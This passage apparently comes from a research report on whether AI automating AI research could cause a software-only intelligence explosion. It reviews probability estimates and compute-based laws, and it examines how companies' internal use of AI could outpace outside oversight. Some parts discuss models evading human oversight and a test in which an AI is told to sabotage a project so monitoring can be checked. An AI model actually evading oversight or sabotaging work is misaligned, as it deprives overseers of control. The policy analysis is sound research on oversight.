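Several experiments in 2026 came close to this design, using AI agents instead of human researchers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research projects on more powerful chips (H100s). The average automated review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper attributes the low scores to poor experiment design rather than a lack of compute. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents normally had three full training runs for each task. When they could instead divide the compute of two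 of those runs among experiments of any size, their results generally got worse.

Both results suggest that poor judgement limited the agents more than a shortage of compute did. The results therefore don't support sceptics who stress compute, but they don't help proponents much either. Agents that can't use extra compute well aren't yet the kind of researcher the hypothesis is about, and compute could become the bottleneck as soon as their judgement improves.

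### Separating data from algorithms

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. They think a software explosion would be less likely if data were the main source. Statistical studies can't easily isolate the effect of data, because new models usually combine new data with new methods. These studies are also easy to misread. The blog post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* includes a later correction by its author about what the underlying paper had found.

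Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that separates the effects of data and model design. The experimenters trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while updating the model design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

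The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent, but their figures leave room for doubt. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, whereas updating both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

The experiment's largest training runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, which would take one H100 roughly seven hours and cost less than $20 at the rental price in TasteVal. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. But the choice of data still matters at larger scales. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of 8-billion-parameter models, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Three modern datasets gave average scores of 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1, a wider spread than the gain from the new model component that the paper was testing.

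It is less clear that a large role for data favours the sceptics. Most of the datasets in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were selected from the same huge collection of web pages, so the gains came largely from choosing better pages. Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by trying different selections and measuring the results. Data would limit them only if they ran out of good pages to select and AI-generated text couldn't replace those pages, and the experiment tested neither condition. It also covered only pretraining, whereas many of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning.

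### Checking whether small results hold at large scale

The third proposal is to take methods that work in small training runs and test them in large ones. If small runs reliably predicted which methods work best in large ones, a company could search for better software with little compute, as proponents hope. If the methods' rankings changed as models grew, the company would have to keep running large tests.

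Cost is the main obstacle. At the same rates as the data experiment, one run with 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, and a fair comparison needs at least two runs, one with the new method and one without. Ho and Whitfill note that few organisations could afford to test anything at the scale of a leading model. The organisations that can afford it have little reason to publish which methods worked.

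The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are a partial version of such a test on tiny models. Most of the Transformer's newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size the researchers tested, as did the choice between two standard training methods, but the Transformer's own savings varied with size. Muon is encouraging for proponents because METR (2026) reports that it spread from the small speedrun to frontier models.

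Success stories like Muon can mislead, since nobody hears about the ideas that companies dropped after a poor small test but that might have worked at large scale. Sceptics also risk reading too much into a gain that depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues could extrapolate the Transformer's growing advantage because it was already visible among the models they trained. If researchers can predict a method's value at large scale from the trend across small runs, they don't need a large run to discover it. The most useful experiment would therefore be to have researchers forecast large-scale results from small runs, then score the forecasts.

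Ho and Whitfill suggest looking at who makes the important discoveries, which would need no new training runs. If the same people keep making them wherever they work, insight probably comes from talent. If the discoveries come from whichever company has the most chips, compute probably matters more. The best researchers tend to join the companies with the most chips, so the comparison would have to focus on people who moved somewhere with much less compute.

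## Published probability estimates

Few researchers have estimated the probability of a software-only intelligence explosion, and those who have were mostly answering different questions. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI has taken over AI research, hardware stays constant and people don't hold progress back, but they give no number. They add that nobody can be confident either way.

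Nine days later, Davidson gave a "very tentative" range of 10 to 40 per cent in his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective compute measures progress by how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model.

Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50 per cent, in the discussion of a post by Greenblatt and Mallen. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives dates with ranges instead of a probability. The table lists these alongside the two simulations from earlier sections.

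| Source | Date | Event | Conditions | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, Forethought | March 2025 | Software progress keeps accelerating | Full automation, fixed hardware, no social brake | "At least decently likely" | Judgement, based on estimates of r |
| Davidson, Forethought | April 2025 | 100,000-fold gain in effective compute in under a year | No new hardware | 10–40% | Judgement, after weighing compute bottlenecks |
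| Greenblatt, in Greenblatt and Mallen | Early 2025 | Accelerating software progress can bring a gain of over 500-fold above trend | Research compute fixed, no deadline | About 50% | Rough calculation and judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | August 2025 | Progress accelerates after the initial jump | Full automation, fixed compute, no pauses | About 60% | Chosen range for r |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | August 2025 | At least 3 years of progress in one year | Same | About 60% | Simulation |
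| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | August 2025 | At least 10 years of progress in one year | Same | About 20% | Simulation |
| METR | August 2025 | Six years of growth in effective compute within two years, before 2029 | None, and compute may grow | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Survey medians |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | No probability; 80% interval from May 2027 to 2034 | Judgement about each stage |
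| Tadepalli | October 2026 | Lasting acceleration of any size | Fixed chips and staff, no shortage of experiment compute | 49% of draws, which is not a probability | Simulation |

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The estimates are for events of very different sizes. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain, five years (Davidson's threshold) is a 100,000-fold gain, and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. Greenblatt's event, a 500-fold gain, is the smallest and has no time limit.

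Davidson's estimate of 10 to 40 per cent is compatible with the higher estimate of 60 per cent that he published with Houlden four months later. The simulation gave 57 per cent for three years of progress and 18 per cent for ten, so its figure for five years must lie between the two.

Davidson's choice of threshold matters because he thinks a shortage of experiment compute would make little difference early in an explosion but could make a big difference after several tenfold gains. If he had estimated the probability of only a hundredfold gain, his figure would presumably have been higher.

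The simulation assumes that scarce compute puts no upper limit on research speed. Davidson had already called this assumption probably a bit too optimistic in the Forethought note. The simulation's estimate of 60 per cent is therefore too high for anyone who takes the compute objection seriously.

The survey figures are lower than Forethought's partly because the forecasters also had to consider whether AI would automate research in time. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that post-training was the most likely source of a sudden acceleration. Their answers are therefore largely about software, even though acceleration from extra chips would also count.

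METR also asked for conditional forecasts. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, which is close to Forethought's view. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. If AI only outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the median probabilities of that acceleration were 20.5 per cent for experts and 18 per cent for superforecasters. Those forecasts still had the 2029 deadline.

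Greenblatt and Mallen also give two higher figures for a different outcome, in which AI that could plausibly take over the world arrives before any developer has used AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above trend. They put the chance that this is feasible at 75 per cent, given AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040, and the chance that it happens in practice at 60 per cent. These are not estimates of a software explosion, because the outcome does not require an accelerating loop. A one-time speed-up or a single large algorithmic advance might be enough.

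Jaffe and Sherburn report 51 per cent for the AI Futures Project's model. Like Tadepalli's 49 per cent, this is a share of simulations, so it depends on the spread chosen for the inputs.

The dates in *AI 2027* also seem more certain than they are when given without their ranges. The median for a superintelligent AI researcher is November 2027, but the 80 per cent interval extends to 2034, which leaves about a one-in-ten chance of a later date if the two tails are equal. For AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task, the median is April 2028 and the interval runs past 2100.

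### From a conditional estimate to a forecast

Forethought's 60 per cent estimate assumes full automation, so someone who thinks full automation is 50 years away can accept the estimate without expecting an explosion this decade. A forecast would also need a probability that full automation happens by some date.

In 2026, Greenblatt estimated the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 per cent, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). The example below rounds this up to 30 per cent.

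The second step is that progress then accelerates. Its probability is 58 per cent, the share of Forethought's range for r that lies above 1. The third step is that, if progress accelerates, three years of progress happen in one year. Forethought doesn't publish a probability for this step. A rough rerun of its procedure, varying r and the initial jump and keeping the other inputs at their medians, gives about 85 per cent.

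| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation by the end of 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| Progress then accelerates | 58% | 17% |
| Three years of progress fit into one | 85% | 15% |

The last two steps are each more likely than not, but the combined probability is 15 per cent. Three equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 79 per cent to give an even chance overall.

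Forethought's published 57 per cent can replace the second and third steps together. Multiplying it by 30 per cent gives 17 per cent, slightly more than the three-step total, because a large initial jump can compress three years of progress into one even if progress then slows. Using the 57 per cent for the third step alone would wrongly reduce the total to 10 per cent, because the figure already includes the simulations in which progress fades and the chain would count that risk twice.

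The total depends heavily on the deadline. Before his revision, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at around 15 per cent. Using that figure would halve the total to about 9 per cent. In an earlier interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of being able to largely automate AI research at about 25 per cent within four years and about 50 per cent within eight. Using the eight-year figure would raise the total to about 28 per cent.

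Even these totals leave out some steps. Greenblatt's interview figures were for the capability existing, whether or not a company fully used it, while Forethought's simulation assumes that a company deploys it and never pauses. The simulation also starts with 30 fast copies of the AI for every human researcher, but the first AI to meet Greenblatt's standard might be slower or more expensive to run.

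### When the steps are correlated

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The figures above come from separate estimates, and Forethought's 58 per cent was not conditional on automation arriving by 2028. If the same facts make both early automation and acceleration more likely, treating the steps as independent makes the product too low.

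Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard for AI. If it is easy, full automation by 2028 has a 50 per cent chance, and progress then has an 86 per cent chance of accelerating. If it is hard, the chances are 10 and 30 per cent. The averages are 30 and 58 per cent, as in the chain, and multiplying them gives 17 per cent. But the chance of both happening is 23 per cent, the average of 43 per cent in the easy case and 3 per cent in the hard case. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because automation by 2028 would be evidence that AI research is easy for AI, which makes acceleration more likely.

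Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner full automation arrives, the less likely it is that r has already fallen below 1, which is a reason to expect some correlation in reality. Forethought's median r of 1.2 includes a reduction of 0.5 for ideas that researchers will have used up by 2030. With two fewer years of progress at the same rate, the reduction would be about 0.34, the median r would be about 1.36, and the chance of acceleration would rise from 58 to 64 per cent.

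That adjustment assumes that early automation leaves more ideas undiscovered. But if automation came early because software had improved unusually fast, researchers might already have discovered as many ideas as they would have if automation had come later.

The effect of correlation can also be small. In Tadepalli's simulation, the efficiency condition holds in 56 per cent of draws and the capability condition in 85 per cent. Multiplying these gives 48 per cent, close to the 49 per cent of draws in which both hold. The conditions are correlated because slower growth in research staff raises both estimated returns, but most of the other inputs to the two estimates are separate.

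### How much is measured and how much is judged

The chance of acceleration in Forethought's simulation follows directly from the range Forethought chose for r. Forethought started with the measured value of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because better training produces more capable AI researchers, and raised it to 4 to account for post-training. It then lowered the value to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and used-up ideas.

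The final value is close to the measured one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Evidence supports some of these adjustments, but the increase for post-training is mostly judgement. Without it, the median r would be about 0.8 and the chance of acceleration about 41 per cent. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure of their results seriously, but whether the post-training increase is included changes even the first digit.

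Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent also combines data with guesses. He estimates that software for language models improves three- to fourfold a year, hardware grows fourfold, and the effective speed of human research labour grows 1.6-fold. He concludes from guesses and informal polls that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which implies that labour accounts for 60 per cent of research output. He also guesses that each doubling of software efficiency is equivalent to 1.1 doublings of labour.

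Greenblatt interprets his best-guess numbers as favouring an explosion. Putting the same inputs into the formula that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI gives a labour-only return of between 0.87 and 1.09. This range includes the threshold of 1, and fits an even chance better than a lean in either direction. Greenblatt warned that his argument was "a bit sloppy" and might contain errors, and later corrected part of the calculation.

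The survey relies entirely on the judgement of eight experts. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so adding or removing a few people could change the medians greatly.

AI 2027 depends on even less certain quantities, such as how long people without AI help would need to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one that vastly surpasses them. The median estimate is 19 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

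### Why Greenblatt doubled his estimate

Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15 to just under 30 per cent after several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, such as a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He expected a large increase in training compute in 2026 to bring further gains.

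Greenblatt now thinks AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is around 20 times as long as on METR's tests. He had expected it to be about four times as long. On such tasks, AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result.

Checking an idea in most AI research takes expensive experiments or good judgement. Greenblatt found that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. He thought that, at the current rate, AI would need at least several years to use expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers.

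His new estimate raises the probability of the first step in the chain, but it is not new evidence that r is above 1. He also calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they could change if he thought about them longer.

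## Why the process could outpace compute rules and outside observers

Governments find AI hardware easier to regulate than AI software. Advanced chips are physical and expensive, and only a few firms make them, whereas a better training method may be a few pages of code. Lawmakers have therefore used computing power as a rough measure of danger. Some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, and export controls restrict who can buy the best chips. Both approaches assume that a dangerous model needs a lot of hardware, but software progress keeps reducing the amount required.

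New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and both laws define a "large" developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

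### How quickly a fixed threshold falls behind

Suppose a company needs 10^26 operations today to train a model with some dangerous ability. If software progress halves that requirement every 4.5 months, the rate that Chan and colleagues use, then after about 15 months (3.3 halvings) another company could reach the same ability with 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold. If AI researchers tripled the pace, this would take five months.

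The starting rate is uncertain. The table applies the same calculation to several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | What the estimate covers | Time until a tenfold cheaper model | At three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 12 months | 4 months |
| 6.3-fold | The 4.5-month halving above | 15 months | 5 months |
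| 3-fold | Pretraining | 25 months | 8 months |
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 68 months | 23 months |

The bottom row is based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest gains appear only at large scale. It may be the most relevant row for a developer with few chips. In that case, a threshold could last for years at the present pace, but less than two years if the pace tripled.

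Laws are slow by comparison. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after the first vote. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 months, it falls 16-fold in that time. At triple the pace, it falls about 4,000-fold.

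California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise on refining the law's scope as technology advances, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The first assessment is due in January 2027, with another every year, according to a later analysis. Between two yearly assessments, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall about sixfold at the present pace and 256-fold at triple the pace. The department can only advise, so the legislature would still have to change the law.

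The leading companies would be the last to fall below the threshold. At the speed of the small data experiments described earlier, 100,000 H100 chips perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and a million chips take three days. According to Morrison Foerster, the total includes later modifications to a model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into many small steps. The models below the threshold would mostly come from smaller developers who reproduce an ability with less compute.

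A training threshold measures the wrong compute for detecting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. A company could multiply its AI workforce and experiments many times over without changing the training compute that the law counts.

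### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the terms several times. If the controls leave a rival with a tenth as many chips as the leading company, the rival can't match the leader's newest model using the same methods. Once software has become ten times as efficient, the rival can match the model that the leader has today. The controls would then have delayed the rival by 15 months at the present pace of software progress, or by five months at triple that pace.

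That assumes the rival learns the new methods or finds them itself. DeepSeek has shown that a company with limited access to advanced chips can do a good deal of both. But if the leading company kept its discoveries secret, the controls could matter more during a software explosion than they do now. The company with more chips could run more AI researchers and experiments, and its rival would have to make the same discoveries with far fewer of each. Software progress therefore makes export controls less effective at denying a country a particular ability, but not necessarily less effective at keeping it behind.

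### Why outsiders might notice late

The public usually learns what a model can do after its release, when customers use it and researchers test it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that the public gets no such evidence about a model used only inside a company. The internal version may also be more dangerous than the models the company sells. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

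An explosion on existing chips would also leave few physical traces. Analysts can follow the construction of data centres and estimate their power supply, but the company would be changing only what its chips were doing. If it moved half of them from serving customers to research, customers might notice higher prices or tighter limits on use, but they would have trouble telling this apart from a shortage caused by strong demand.

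Company reports could arrive too late to be useful. In the median run of Forethought's simulation, the first year's worth of AI progress, measured at the recent rate, takes 2.7 months. A report written every three months would then cover more than a year's worth of progress that had already happened.

Kwon and Casper identify a related problem with deciding when a model needs a new assessment. Suppose a company assesses an internal system in January, then trains it a little further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change seemed large enough to report. An internal system may not have separate versions that a regulator can check one at a time, as a product released to customers does.

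### What the law requires about internal use

Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must also review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively", so it's unclear whether the word refers to the number of users, the hours of work or how much the company relies on the results.

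The table compares the main provisions as Kwon and Casper describe them, with California's reporting schedule taken from the legislature's analysis.

| Provision | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Confidential, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential, every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
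| Deadline if people face imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Legal protection for staff who report concerns | Yes, for those who manage critical safety risks | None |
| Register of large developers | None | Yes, with renewal every two years |

The confidential summaries could give officials an early warning, but officials can't easily check them. Neither law requires companies to hand over the underlying test data or provides for independent verification. California also exempts the risk assessments from its public-records law, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill, so outside researchers can't check them either.

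The European rules are less explicit. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that this exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Nobody had tested these boundaries when they wrote in January 2026.

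A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Developers who follow it must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. They must also update their assessment when a model's abilities change materially, including when it gains new tools, but they decide which changes are material.

The Code requires a detailed report on a model only when a company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. But they also cite a passage in the Act that counts a model as on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If that passage applies to internal research systems, the detailed report should be due for them as well. If it doesn't,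 European regulators would not learn much about an explosion while it was happening.

A federal bill introduced in the United States in September 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and models, but investigations would be hard to start because officials would first have to know that the developer had something worth examining. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model was released outside the company, so a company could run a very capable internal system for years without triggering it.

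### What companies could report

Most of the evidence that would reveal an explosion is inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies could track. The table lists six of them, the main reason each could mislead, and how reluctant a company might be to share each one.

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | Why it could mislead | Commercial sensitivity |
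|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that runs AI inside the company | AI is doing more research | Customer demand also affects the share | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Training runs may have grown, or chip prices changed | Moderate |
| Yearly reduction in compute needed for a fixed test score | Software is improving faster | Larger training runs can cause part of the gain | Low to moderate |
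| Researchers' time spent directing and checking AI | People are handing over the work | Company priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |
| AI's part in decisions such as launching training runs | AI is taking over judgement as well as execution | Staff may understate AI's role | High |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The company relies on AI to act alone | Written rules may differ from practice | Moderate to high |

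The first and fifth rows are especially relevant to the feedback loop, and companies have the strongest reasons to keep them secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They also propose indicators of human control. For example, a company could count the errors in AI-generated work that reviewers miss, or instruct an AI system to sabotage a test project and see whether the company's monitoring catches it.

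Many of the indicators show automation only after it has happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures. If nothing can substitute for the tasks that only people can do, cutting those tasks from 2 to 1 per cent of research doubles the maximum output, but measured automation rises only from 98 to 99 per cent. The number of human researchers could mislead by rising as automation advances, because companies may hire more people as long as some tasks still need them.

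In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose that governments require standard reports from companies at the frontier of automated AI research. These reports would include the share of research contributions that AI produces, the speed of efficiency improvements, and the procedures for giving AI more internal work. They would also cover the quantities that determine whether an explosion is possible, such as how much experiments and training runs delay progress.

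METR researchers make a similar request in their research note, which acknowledges that companies have released a lot of useful data but says they could release much more. Their list appears in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who consider three unknowns the most important:

- how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies
- how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers
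- how much AI contributes directly, for instance its share of technical advances

Public data on how AI companies divide their compute are poor. One estimate is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute. This conflicts with the press report that Whitfill and Wu used, in which research compute cost only a third as much as training compute. No company publishes the share of its compute that it uses to run AI systems as researchers. Outsiders also have to guess how much compute recent models took to train, because many leading companies stopped publishing this in 2024.

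Some requests would be easy for companies to meet. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would bear directly on whether compute is a bottleneck.

### Voluntary disclosure and evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how often people intervene. But according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues' *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has said at what level of these figures it would limit automation. The companies' safety policies contain thresholds for AI research ability. The paper cites Anthropic's, which describes AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Each company judges for itself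 whether it has reached such a threshold and chooses which figures to publish.

Outside evaluators working inside a company could check both. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require this at some companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site. The evaluators could examine an internal model before staff began using it widely, instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

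With such access, METR could estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, though it had to rely on the company's own index. An evaluator who needs a company's permission also can't be sure of keeping access when the findings become inconvenient. Even with permanent access, an evaluator could only reveal a problem, and someone would still need the authority to act on it.

### Data centres as a remaining point of control

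A software explosion needs no new chips, but it still depends on existing ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be millions of AI researchers, and running them would take all the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models. Anyone who could inspect or shut down the data centres would keep a good deal of control over the process.

Forethought's figures allow a rough estimate of what a compute limit could achieve. They give research labour and experiment compute an exponent of 0.3 each, so cutting the chips a company uses for both to a tenth would make software progress about four times slower at any given level of software quality. In the median run, the first doubling after full automation would take about six weeks instead of 11 days. A limit that strict would be hard to impose, but it would slow progress enough for quarterly reports to capture at least part of it.

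Even under a fixed limit on chips, the AI workforce could grow as software improved. Regulators would also have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre's power use can show that its chips are busy, but not whether they are serving customers or running AI researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels each job by purpose, though the company would operate that software and someone would need to verify the labels.

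Kwon and Casper consider a simpler rule, under which legal duties would begin once a company had used a set amount of compute to run a model. This would be harder to evade than a rule that depends on how the company describes the work, and it would count compute that a training threshold leaves out. But a large amount of harmless use could trigger it before a small amount of dangerous research did.

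Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work with data-centre operators in advance on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. They also warn that a government could abuse this power to slow every company except one it favoured. An international limit would need a way to check that countries were complying, since each would otherwise have a reason to continue in secret.

Competition could make a secret explosion less dangerous if other companies caught up quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that delay stayed the same during an explosion, no company could keep an ability to itself for long, and outsiders could study a similar model soon afterwards. But in the first four months of Forethought's median run, AI makes as much progress as it would in about a year and a half at the recent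 rate, so a four-month lead would mean a much larger gap in ability than it does now. Faster competitors would narrow that gap, but powerful models would then also reach developers whose training runs and revenues were too small for the American laws to cover.
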